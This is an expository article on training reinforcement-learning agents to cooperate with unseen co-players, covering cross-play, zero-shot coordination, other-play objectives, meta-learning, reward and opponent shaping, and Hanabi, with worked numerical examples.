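# Meta-learning and other-play objectives for training agents to cooperate with unseen co-players

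## Why agents that train together fail with strangers

Agents usually learn a cooperative game by playing it with copies of themselves. They often score very well with those copies but badly with anyone else, including agents that the same program trained from a different random starting point. Other-play objectives and meta-learning are two approaches to training agents that can cooperate with co-players they never met in training. An other-play objective scores a policy by how well it does with partners that are not its exact copies. In the original other-play algorithm, the partner is the same policy with interchangeable parts of the game, such as left and right, randomly relabelled. In related methods, the partner is a policy from a varied training population. Meta-learning trains the agent to adjust to a co-player during the game.

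### Agents, returns and games

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step, an agent observes part or all of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. It chooses using its policy, a rule that gives each action a probability based on what the agent has observed. In most current work, a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's weights. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, one complete play of the game. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The learning algorithm searches for a policy with a high expected return.

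In a multi-agent game, several agents share an environment, and the next state and each agent's reward depend on what all of them do. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts these games by their rewards. In a fully cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. In a competitive game, the rewards sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. In a mixed-motive game, each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests overlap only in part. Sharing a reward requires more than having symmetric goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of two agents that both want a prize only one can win, and so have symmetric goals but no common interest. They would have a common interest if they were teammates who won or lost the prize together.

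### Self-play and the limits of its guarantee

In self-play, one learner controls all the players and improves their policies together. The method needs no human data because a simulator can generate as many games as the learner can use. It produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker.

Theory also gives a reason to trust self-play in two-player zero-sum games. Suppose self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. If a stranger replaces the opponent and plays differently, the stranger cannot earn more than the equilibrium opponent did, and since the rewards sum to zero, the trained agent cannot earn less. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that plays each move a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent.

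The argument fails when the players want the same thing, because a partner who departs from the equilibrium then hurts both. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) defines a strategy's "vulnerability" as the return it earned with its training co-players minus the lowest return it could earn with new ones. At an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, this is never above zero. But if two players each choose *a* or *b* and score 1 only if they match, a strategy that learned to always choose *a* with its training partner can lose the entire payoff with a new partner who chooses *b*.

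Suppose two drivers meet on a road and each keeps to the left or the right. They score 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they do not. A pair that trains together will settle on one side and score 1. The game favours neither side, so chance events early in training decide which one they choose. If each training run is equally likely to end on the left or the right, drivers from two independent runs will agree half the time and score 0.5 on average. Each driver still plays optimally with the partner it trained with. When success requires three independent agreements of this kind, strangers match on all three only one time in eight.

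Such an agreement is a convention. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, use the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with more than one solution. Conventions are not a problem in themselves, and people rely on them heavily. Fukushima and Puphal studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give each other a limited number of hints. They calculated the exact probability that each played card would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. In 425 human games, plays failed about 26 percentage points less often than calculated. Most of this difference presumably comes from players reading more into hints than their literal content, though, as Fukushima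 and Puphal note, a partner who chooses to hint at playable cards would also produce a gap.

Conventions do harm when two agents follow different ones without knowing it. A case study in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* used two copies of GPT-3.5, one fine-tuned to yield to the right for emergency vehicles (the American practice) and the other to yield to the left (the Indian practice). Models without this fine-tuning failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the fine-tuned pair failed in 31 of 40. The test was small, the models are old, and the experimenters created the clash on purpose, so the result illustrates the harm a mismatch can do but not how often training creates one.

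### Measuring the damage with cross-play

Cross-play directly tests how well agents cooperate with strangers. Researchers train several teams separately, then form new teams from their members. For two-player games, the results fit in a square table with one row and one column for each training run. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, where both policies come from the same run, and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. When the runs use the same method and differ only in the random seed, the test is called inter-seed cross-play.

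Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced an early form of this, called joint-policy correlation, in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They defined the average proportional loss as (*D* − *O*) / *D*, where *D* is the mean of the diagonal and *O* is the mean of the remaining cells. For the driving game, the loss is (1 − 0.5) / 1, or 50 per cent. They applied the measure to pairs of agents that learned side by side in small grid worlds, each treating the other as part of its surroundings. In Laser Tag, an agent scores by hitting the other with a light beam; in Gathering, it collects apples; and in Pathfind, both agents score when both have reached their destinations.

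| Game and map | Trained together (*D*) | Trained apart (*O*) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser Tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser Tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

The agents lost almost nothing in the last two games, presumably because those games do not require coordination, as Lanctot and colleagues suggest. In Laser Tag, the losses grew with the size of the map, as each agent saw less of it. Laser Tag is not a shared-reward game, so agents can also over-adapt to their training partners in mixed-motive games.

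More recent benchmarks show larger gaps. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reprints baseline results for Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which two players share one reward. In one kitchen layout, self-play agents averaged 172 with their own training partners and 36 with agents trained from different random seeds. In another layout, the averages were 145 and −81. The average of 36 had a standard deviation of 82, which suggests that some pairs happened to be compatible while others failed outright.

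Agents trained by self-play do not always fail with strangers. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from five independently trained seeds had nearly the same success and realism in cross-play as in self-play. Perhaps real road maps leave fewer choices open than a simple choice between left and right. A designer has to run the cross-play test to find out whether a given game has the problem.

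Chirra and colleagues call high inter-seed cross-play necessary but not sufficient for cooperating with strangers. For example, if a training program had a hidden bias towards the left, drivers from all its seeds would score 1 with each other but 0 with drivers from a program biased towards the right. A low score shows that some convention caused the failure, but Fukushima and Puphal point out that it doesn't identify which one.

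### Strangers at first sight, and strangers one can learn about

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) formalized the problem of cooperating with strangers as zero-shot coordination. Several designers build agents separately for a game they all know. They may agree in advance on a learning rule, but not on the particular strategies it will produce. Their agents then meet once and play, with no time to update. The paper's proposed solution, other-play, trains a policy against copies of itself relabelled by the game's symmetries. The zero-shot setting severely limits coordination in some games. For example, if two drivers have no shared labels for the sides of the road, no learning rule can make them coordinate with probability above 0.5 in a single meeting.

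Ad hoc teamwork is an older and looser problem than zero-shot coordination. A typical example is a robot that joins an existing robot soccer team and has to work out during the match what its teammates can do and how they play. According to Hu and colleagues, an ad hoc teammate may learn during the interaction and has to cope with arbitrary teammates, whereas zero-shot coordination assumes that the partner's designer was also preparing for strangers.

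The chance to learn helps a lot if the two drivers meet a hundred times. Suppose each driver keeps its side after a success and picks a side at random after a clash. Each meeting until the first success then has an even chance of succeeding, so the pair should expect one clash in total and a score of about 99 out of 100. The same rule works equally well with a partner who never changes sides. A slightly different rule, switching sides after every clash, would fail badly if both drivers followed it, because after one clash they would both keep switching and clash every time.

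A policy can adapt in this way without any change to its weights if it takes the whole history of play as input, since it can then treat different partners differently. *ConventionPlay* (2026) allows for such policies by defining a convention as a set of policies and letting these sets overlap. If the conventions were English and French, a bilingual agent would belong to both. The boundary between the two research problems has therefore blurred. Some Overcooked V2 layouts require partners to form a convention during play, but Chirra and colleagues still classify the task as zero-shot coordination.

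In-context learning means adapting within an episode from the history so far, without changing the weights. Meta-learning can produce it by training the agent across many tasks or co-players, so that a good return depends on adapting quickly to each new one. The drivers' rule above came from a human, and meta-learning would have to discover something like it through reward. For example, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trains networks in 100-round games against co-players with randomly generated strategies. The network gets no label for its co-player and has to infer what it is facing from the history of the game. Learning therefore happens slowly in the weights over the course of training and quickly in the network's response to a particular co-player. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans,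 Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) extends the history over several episodes, so that an agent can observe how its co-players' policies change as they learn.

### The prisoner's dilemma

With a shared reward, agents that train together at least succeed with each other. Under mixed motives they may fail even at that. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment to cooperate or to defect. Weis and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues both use these payoffs, with the row player's reward first:

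| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | (1, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| **Defect** | (2, −1) | (0, 0) |

In a single round, defection is better whatever the co-player does. It earns 2 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

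Repeating the game changes this, provided the players do not know which round is the last. If they did, they would have no reason to cooperate in that round, hence none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. The tit-for-tat strategy cooperates first and then copies the co-player's previous move. Always cooperating with it yields 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ), while always defecting yields 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards. When γ is at least one half, neither always defecting nor alternating between the two moves beats always cooperating. Two tit-for-tat players are then at an equilibrium, but so are two players who always defect.

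Independent learners tend to converge on the bad equilibrium, mutual defection. Early in training, a co-player's moves are close to random and hardly depend on what happened before. Against a co-player that cooperates half the time regardless, cooperation yields 0 per round on average and defection yields 1, so both learners drift towards defection. Once both defect, a learner that cooperates alone gets −1. Reciprocating would raise its return only if the co-player already responded to reciprocity. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, studied naive learners, each of which updated its policy to raise its own return and treated the other as a static part of the environment. Randomly initialised naive learners defected with high probability even when each had the exact gradient of its own return, so noisy gradient estimates did not cause the defection.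 The networks that Weis and colleagues trained solely against another learner could read the history, but they also collapsed into mutual defection.

Most exceptions involve Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each situation. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved that two players who share one table of estimates can move from constant defection to a cooperative strategy if the initial estimates are optimistic enough. Under this strategy, called win-stay, lose-shift, a player cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and otherwise defects. However, the result requires a weaker temptation to defect than the payoff table above contains. With that table's payoffs, a player who defects once against win-stay, lose-shift earns 2, then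 0 in a round of mutual defection, after which cooperation resumes. Steady cooperation would have earned 1 in each of those rounds. The totals are equal, so any discounting makes the defection more profitable and the strategy unstable.

In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) study two learners that have separate tables and never stop exploring. Such a pair never settles permanently on one combination of strategies, so they measured the share of time it spends in each. For some payoffs and learning parameters, the pair spent most of its time in cooperative combinations. They found that this again depends on how stable win-stay, lose-shift is compared with constant defection, so cooperation between independent learners is possible but sensitive to the exact payoffs.

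## What an other-play reward pays for, and what a shaping reward pays for

The same game with the same payoffs can reward very different behaviour, because an agent's return depends on its co-player. Let *J*(π, ρ) be the expected return of an agent that follows policy π while its co-player follows policy ρ:

*J*(π, ρ) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

Here *rₜ* is the agent's reward at step *t*, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over chance events in the game and the players' random choices. When the players share one reward, *J* is the same for both. Under mixed motives, *J*(π, ρ) includes only the rewards of the agent that follows π.

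### Copies, fixed partners and other learned policies

Self-play maximises *J*(π, π), the return when a policy π plays with an exact copy of itself. Training with a fixed partner maximises *J*(π, ρ₀), where ρ₀ is a single unchanging policy. An other-play reward, in the broad sense, is the average return with other learned policies, E[*J*(π, ρ)] with ρ ~ *D*, where the co-player ρ is drawn at random from a probability distribution *D* over those policies. If *D* gives equal weight to two policies, the other-play reward is the plain average of the returns with each.

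The difference shows up when drivers in the driving game can also pull over and wait. If either driver pulls over, both score 0.7, whatever the other does. Each row below shows the scores of the same three policies under one objective.

| Objective | Formula | Keep left | Keep right | Pull over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play return | *J*(π, π) | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Return with a fixed partner who keeps left | *J*(π, ρ₀) | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
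| Other-play reward, with half the partners on each side | E[*J*(π, ρ)], ρ ~ *D* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

In self-play, keeping to either side of the road scores higher than pulling over. With a fixed partner who keeps left, the best policy is to keep left. Only the other-play reward favours pulling over, and this depends on *D*. If more than 70 per cent of the partners kept left, keeping left would be best. An other-play reward therefore prepares an agent for the partners in *D*, and for strangers only to the extent that they resemble those partners.

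### The narrow and broad senses of other-play

In the narrow sense, "other-play" is the algorithm that Hu and colleagues introduced. It maximises the average of *J*(π, *g*(π)), where *g* is a randomly chosen symmetry of the game and *g*(π) is the same policy with its labels changed accordingly. The partners are relabelled copies of π rather than a population trained beforehand, so they change whenever π changes. A driver who always keeps left is paired half the time with a copy that keeps left and half the time with one that keeps right, and so scores 0.5, as in the bottom row of the table. In other games, the two senses can differ, because separate training runs may produce partners that no relabelling of π would produce.

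Meulemans and colleagues use the phrase "other-play reward" in the captions of two appendix plots, where it means the reward that a learned policy earns against "the other learned policy" in its training group. The same plots show a "shaping reward", which is the reward the policy earns against naive learners, not a bonus added by a designer. In the experiments with neural networks, a learning-aware agent is never paired with itself, so its training fits the broad sense of other-play.

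However, the two policies in those plots trained in the same group, so their score would belong on the diagonal of a cross-play table. A high score shows that a policy can cooperate with something other than its exact copy, but it is weak evidence that the policy can cooperate with partners from another training run. *D* has to contain policies from separate runs to measure that.

Many papers use the broad idea of other-play without the term. Weis and colleagues, for example, have each agent play half of its training games against another learning agent and half against randomly generated strategies, but they do not call this other-play. Only the games against the learning agent provide an other-play reward as defined here, because the generated strategies are not learned.

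### Why a single partner invites overfitting

To a learner, a fixed partner is part of the environment, so the game becomes a single-agent problem. The best solution exploits everything predictable about that partner, including its mistakes. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a script that always cooperates is to defect in every round for a reward of 2, but the same policy does badly against a tit-for-tat player.

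A sensible fixed partner can also leave gaps in what the agent learns. If the scripted partner plays tit-for-tat and the players care enough about the future, always cooperating is a best reply. The agent never meets an unprovoked defection, so training doesn't teach it how to respond to one. If it were later paired with a player who always defects, it would lose 1 in every round. Hand-written partners also reflect the designer's guess about how partners behave, which may be wrong.

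Learned partners are less likely than scripted ones to have obvious weaknesses. A script that always cooperates keeps cooperating however badly the other player treats it. A learner in its place would gain 1 per round by switching to defection, so training tends to remove this weakness. Learned partners also use the conventions that training produces. If different runs settle on different conventions, a policy that works with only one convention scores lower when its reward is averaged over partners from those runs.

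A single learned policy with frozen weights is still a fixed partner, and an agent can overfit to it just as badly. Several learned partners don't help much if they all behave alike. For example, independent learners in the prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting, and the best reply to constant defectors is to defect. If the partners keep learning during training, *D* changes, and a policy that scored well early may score badly later. Much of the work on partner pools therefore concerns which policies to put into *D*.

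### Paying the agent extra

"Shaping" has two unrelated meanings in this field. In the older one, a designer adds a term to the game's reward to help an agent learn. For example, a football team rewarded only for goals gets very little information about which earlier moves were useful, so the designer might add a small reward for moving the ball forward.

Adding a shaping reward changes what the agent is trained to maximize, so the agent may learn to collect the bonus at the expense of the real objective. *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025) gives an example from the video game StarCraft. Agents controlling a small team of marines received a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, which was too sparse to learn from. The experimenters added a bonus for dealing damage but not for staying alive. Agents trained on the bonus, either alone or added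 to the true reward, won only about half their battles. Agents won nearly all of them when they learned a separate policy for each reward and a controller, trained only on winning, chose between the two policies.

A bonus of a particular form avoids this problem. The designer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which says how promising the state looks. When the game moves from state *s* to state *s′*, the agent receives the extra reward

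*F*(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Moving to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. Over two steps, from *s*₀ to *s*₁ to *s*₂, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] = γ²Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₀)

The potential of the intermediate state cancels. Over a whole episode, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel in the same way, and if the final state has potential 0, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. Every policy starts from the same state, so the bonus shifts all their returns by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

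Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such a bonus preserves a single agent's optimal policy. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the result to games. If the other players' policies stay the same, the bonus doesn't change a player's best replies, so the Nash equilibria also stay the same, however many players receive such a bonus. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) also proved a converse, that for any state-based bonus without this form, there may be a game in which it creates a false equilibrium. *ARMS* (2026), which automates the design of shaping rewards, still cites the 2011 result for the multi-agent case.

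Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve a game's equilibria, but this is also a limitation when agents must cooperate with strangers. "Both keep left" and "both keep right" are equilibria of the driving game, so the shaping bonus cannot remove either one.

### When shaping helps partners but not strangers

Devlin and Kudenko tested their result in a small two-player game. The first player chooses between a safe route, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, each player chooses *a* or *b*, and they receive 10 if they match and −10 if they do not. The game's three equilibria are taking the safe route, matching on *a*, and matching on *b*.

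In one version, the designers gave the start a potential of 5, the risky choice 10 and a successful match 15, with 0 everywhere else and no discounting. If the end of the episode also has potential 0, the bonuses on the way to a match are +5, +5 and −15. On the way to a mismatch they are +5, −10 and 0, and on the safe route they are −5, 0 and 0. The bonuses add up to −5 on every route, as the theorem requires.

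The bonus still affected learning. By the end of training, pairs of Q-learners played one of the two matching equilibria 100 per cent of the time with the bonus, compared with 72 per cent without it. Devlin and Kudenko also tried a misleading potential, which gave 15 to the mismatch instead of the match. Those pairs all took the safe route and never settled on mismatching, because it was still not an equilibrium. Agents did learn to mismatch when given a bonus that was not potential-based. This bonus gave 10 for entering the risky choice and 30 for a mismatch, so mismatching earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 while matching earned 10 + 10 = 20.

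When a game has several equilibria, potential-based shaping can change which one the agents reach, because it changes what they try early on. Devlin and Kudenko proved that it has the same effect as starting a Q-learner with higher value estimates for states of high potential.

All these scores come from agents that trained together. If each run were equally likely to settle on *a* or *b*, two players from separate runs would match half the time on the risky route, for an average score of 0. The table assumes that unshaped pairs that did not learn to match learned to take the safe route, and it ignores exploratory moves.

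| Potential | Trained together | Trained apart (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Favours a match | 10 | 0 |
| None | 9.7 | 2.5 |
| Favours a mismatch | 9 | 9 |

The ranking reverses for strangers. The misleading potential is best because it steers every pair to the safe route. The helpful potential steers every pair to the risky route but does not help them choose between *a* and *b*, because both lead to the same successful state.

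A designer could instead use a bonus that favours one convention. Suppose drivers receive an extra 0.2 for keeping left, so that self-play nearly always settles on the left. Two drivers trained with this bonus will score 1 with each other, not counting the bonus. If one designer rewards the left and the other the right, their drivers will score 0, which is worse than the 0.5 they would average without any bonus. If each designer picks a side at random, the average is 0.5 again, because the random choice has only moved from the training run to the designer.

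A bonus for keeping to one side of the road helps separately trained agents coordinate only if all their designers reward the same side. Zero-shot coordination doesn't let designers agree on particular strategies, so it also rules out agreeing to reward keeping left, which amounts to agreeing on a strategy.

### Being paid while the co-player learns

In its newer meaning, shaping is something one agent does to another. The agent acts so that its co-player will learn behaviour that benefits the agent. Its objective is the co-player shaping return:

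*J*(π, ρ₁) + *J*(π, ρ₂) + … + *J*(π, ρ*ₘ*)

Here *m* is the number of episodes (usually written *M*), and ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the co-player's successive policies. The co-player updates its policy after each episode based on what happened, so ρ₂ depends partly on how the agent played against ρ₁. The formula shows the simple case in which π stays the same, though the actions π selects may depend on what happened in earlier episodes.

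*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a "meta-game". Each step of the meta-game is an entire episode of the original game, and its reward is the ordinary return from that episode. In the paper's experiments with simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma, a meta-game lasted for 100 updates. The agent collects its normal reward, with no added bonus or altered payoff, over a longer period during which the co-player changes.

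The longer period matters because the benefits of influencing a co-player take time to appear. If an agent punishes a defection, it may lose reward in the current episode and gain only after the co-player has updated its policy. The return from a single episode does not include that later gain.

The two kinds of shaping can also occur together. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) lets agents give each other rewards. In the two-player version of its Escape Room game, one agent loses 1 by pulling a lever so that the other can leave through a door and collect 10. Agents that learned independently never earned a positive reward. If the agent at the door gives the other 2 for pulling the lever, the lever-puller gains 1 and the giver keeps 8. For the lever-puller, the 2 is an added reward. The giver learns how much to offer from the return it earns after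 the lever-puller has updated, minus what it gave away, so this learning signal resembles a co-player shaping return.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) combines shaping with payoffs that favor cooperation. In a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, one language-model agent shapes another, but the experimenters also changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation became its best outcome. The experiment therefore cannot show what the shaper would have done with its original payoffs.

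### One game, two rankings

The other-play reward and the co-player shaping return can rank the same policies differently, even with the same payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the co-player's by 2. Consider three policies: always defect, tit-for-tat, and a stingy tit-for-tat that always defects after the co-player defects but cooperates only four times in five after the co-player cooperates. The rewards below are per-round averages over long episodes, so the first few moves have little effect.

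For the other-play reward, suppose the partners are tit-for-tat players from other training runs. Tit-for-tat cooperates with them throughout and earns 1. Always defecting earns nothing after the first round, so it averages 0. The stingy policy's unprovoked defections set off retaliation, and sooner or later both players defect in the same round. Neither cooperates after that, so the stingy policy also averages 0.

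For the co-player shaping return, suppose the co-player is a naive learner that cooperates with probability *q* in every round, whatever happened before. *q* starts at 0.5. After each episode, the learner changes *q* by a quarter of the slope of its own reward with respect to *q*, keeping *q* between 0 and 1.

- Tit-for-tat returns all of the learner's cooperation. The learner earns 2*q* − *q* = *q*, a slope of 1, so *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 1. The agent also earns *q*.
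- The stingy policy cooperates with probability 0.8*q*. The learner earns 1.6*q* − *q* = 0.6*q*, so *q* rises more slowly, through 0.5, 0.65, 0.8 and 0.95 to 1. The agent earns 2*q* − 0.8*q* = 1.2*q*.
- Against constant defection, the learner earns −*q*, so *q* falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0. The agent earns 2*q*.

| Policy | Other-play reward | First episode with the learner | Five episodes while it learns |
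|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | **1.00** | 1.50 |
| Tit-for-tat | **1** | 0.50 | 4.25 |
| Stingy tit-for-tat | 0 | 0.60 | **4.68** |

Each policy scores highest in one column. The stingy policy ties for last under the other-play reward but has the highest co-player shaping return. It is a simple case of extortion, because the learner does best by always cooperating, yet the agent earns twice as much as the learner.

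The rankings also depend on the partners in *D* and on the number of episodes with the naive learner. If the partners in *D* cooperated unconditionally, always defecting would have the highest other-play reward, at 2, and tit-for-tat the lowest, at 1. With the naive learner, always defecting is still ahead of the stingy policy after two episodes, by 1.50 to 1.38, but the stingy policy moves ahead in the third.

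## Other-play in the lever game and Hanabi

Hu and colleagues train an agent with relabelled copies of its own policy, using the rules of the game to determine the relabellings. They tested this algorithm, other-play, first in the lever game, which is small enough to solve by hand, and then in Hanabi with both AI and human partners.

### The lever game

Two strangers face the same ten levers, and each has to pull one without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they receive 1 point, and otherwise nothing. The levers have no labels, so the players can't both decide on "the first one" or "the red one" and can only pull a lever at random. They match one time in ten, for an expected score of 0.1.

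Now suppose that one lever pays only 0.9, while the other nine still pay 1. If both players choose at random among the nine, they match one time in nine and average about 0.11. But only one lever pays 0.9, so both players can identify it without labels and earn 0.9 every time by pulling it. It is therefore by far the best choice for strangers, even though it has the lowest payoff.

Two players who train together have no reason to pull the 0.9-point lever, because they can settle on any of the other nine and score 1. Across 30 random seeds, self-play agents scored 1 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Other-play agents scored 0.9 with both.

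Training against a pool of self-play agents would not solve the problem. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out that an agent trained this way would choose at random among nine levers, since no agent in the pool ever pulls the tenth, the 0.9 lever. The broad and narrow senses of other-play therefore favour different levers. With partners from self-play runs, the broad other-play reward is about 0.11 for each of the nine levers and 0 for the 0.9 lever. The narrow algorithm changes both players' behaviour at once, so they can move to the 0.9 lever together.

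### Symmetries and the other-play objective

A symmetry, written φ, is a one-to-one relabelling of a game's states, observations and actions that satisfies three conditions:

*P*(φ(*s′*) | φ(*s*), φ(*a*)) = *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*)

*R*(φ(*s′*), φ(*a*), φ(*s*)) = *R*(*s′*, *a*, *s*)

*O*(φ(*o*) | φ(*s*), φ(*a*), *i*) = *O*(*o* | *s*, *a*, *i*)

Here *a* is the combined action of all players. Under the first condition, the relabelled game moves between states with the same probabilities as the original. Under the second, it gives the same rewards, and under the third, each player *i* receives the corresponding observations with the same probabilities. Φ is the set of all such relabellings, including the one that changes nothing.

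For example, suppose a robot can move up, down, left or right in a rectangular room that is wider than it is tall, with a goal at the centre. Flipping the room horizontally, vertically or both ways leaves the task unchanged, provided the robot's actions flip too, so Φ has four members, counting the identity. In the second lever game, Φ contains all 362,880 reorderings of the nine equal levers, each of which leaves the 0.9 lever in place.

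A symmetry also relabels a policy. If π takes action *a* after history τ, the policy φ(π) takes action φ(*a*) after history φ(τ). Let π¹ and π² be the two players' parts of a joint policy π. The other-play objective is then

max over π of E[*J*(π¹, φ(π²))], φ ~ Φ

where every φ in Φ is equally likely. If both players always pull lever 3, one of the nine equal levers, their self-play return is 1. Under the other-play objective, the partner's lever is equally likely to be any of the nine, so the return falls to 1/9. If both always pull the 0.9 lever, relabelling has no effect and the return stays at 0.9.

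The same calculation applies to the meaning of signals. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a guessing game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to name it. The reward is 10 for a correct guess and −10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal "on" or "off" without penalty, or show Bob the animal for a penalty of 3. Either player can also end the game for a reward of 1. In self-play, the best policy is a code such as "on means cat", which earns 10. Half of the relabelled partners read the code the other way round, so its other-play return is 0. Showing Bob the animal earns 7 with every partner, so it is the better policy under other-play.

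### The return strangers can expect

Other-play relabels only one of the players, but two strangers may each have broken the symmetries in their own way. Hu and colleagues' first proposition shows that relabelling both players gives the same average return. Formally, the other-play return of π equals the ordinary return of π_Φ, in which each player independently draws a random relabelling from Φ and plays its own part of π under those labels.

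The proof needs two facts. If both players relabel in the same way, their return doesn't change. Two drivers who both swap left and right, for example, still match if they matched before. Also, applying one fixed relabelling after each member of Φ produces every member of Φ exactly once, in a different order. So if φ₂ is a uniformly random relabelling, φ₂ followed by φ₁ is also uniformly random, whatever φ₁ is. With the average taken over both φ₁ and φ₂, the proof runs:

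E[*J*(π¹, φ₂(π²))]

= E[*J*(φ₁(π¹), φ₁(φ₂(π²)))], by the first fact

= E[*J*(φ₁(π¹), φ₂(π²))], by the second

= *J*(π_Φ)

In the lever game, the first line describes a player who always pulls lever 3 and a partner who pulls one of the nine levers at random. In the last line, both players pull one of the nine at random. They match one time in nine in both cases.

Without shared labels, a designer whose agent learned "lever 3" cannot tell which lever that is in the other designer's version of the game. Each agent then behaves like a randomly relabelled version of its policy. The other-play return is therefore the score a policy would earn if two designers trained it separately, and maximising it means looking for the policy that scores highest without shared labels.

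### An equilibrium among learning rules

In zero-shot coordination, each designer chooses a learning rule, which takes a game as input and produces a policy. Hu and colleagues define a meta-equilibrium as a choice of rules where neither designer can gain by switching alone. They state in their second proposition that if one designer uses other-play, the other designer's best rule is also other-play, and that no meta-equilibrium is better than the one in which both use it.

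In a game without labels, a learning rule that can produce a policy π must produce each of its relabelled versions with equal probability, because nothing in the game distinguishes them. Every rule therefore produces a uniform mixture of these versions, and other-play picks the mixture with the highest return.

"Best" does not mean "only", as the second lever game shows. The table gives the expected score for each pair of learning rules.

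| | Partner trained by other-play | Partner trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent trained by other-play** | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Agent trained by self-play** | 0 | 0.11 |

If both designers use self-play, neither can gain by switching to other-play alone, because the other-play agent pulls the 0.9 lever and its self-play partner never does. Other-play helps only if both designers adopt it. The zero-shot setting allows them to agree on this in advance, but a human partner has made no such agreement.

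The second proposition also has a gap, because it assumes that a game has only one best other-play policy. Treutlein and colleagues later showed that a game can have several that are incompatible with each other, so two agents trained by other-play can still fail to coordinate.

The assumption that players share no labels is also stronger than it may seem, because people often coordinate through features that have nothing to do with the payoffs. Hu and colleagues mention the classic question of where to look for a friend you have lost in New York City, which people can answer because some places are better known. If one lever were bright red, two people might well both pull it, but an other-play agent would ignore the colour if it had no effect on the game.

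### Hanabi and its interchangeable colours

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed Hanabi as a test for cooperative AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and sees only the partner's. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

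- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the partner's cards that match. This costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
- **Discard a card.** The team recovers a token, and the player draws a new card.
- **Play a card.** If the card comes next in its colour's stack, it joins the stack. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

Completing a stack also recovers a token. The game ends when the team completes every stack or loses its third life, or when the deck runs out and each player has taken one last turn. The team scores one point for each card in the stacks, up to 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores 0, but Hu and colleagues let such teams keep their points.

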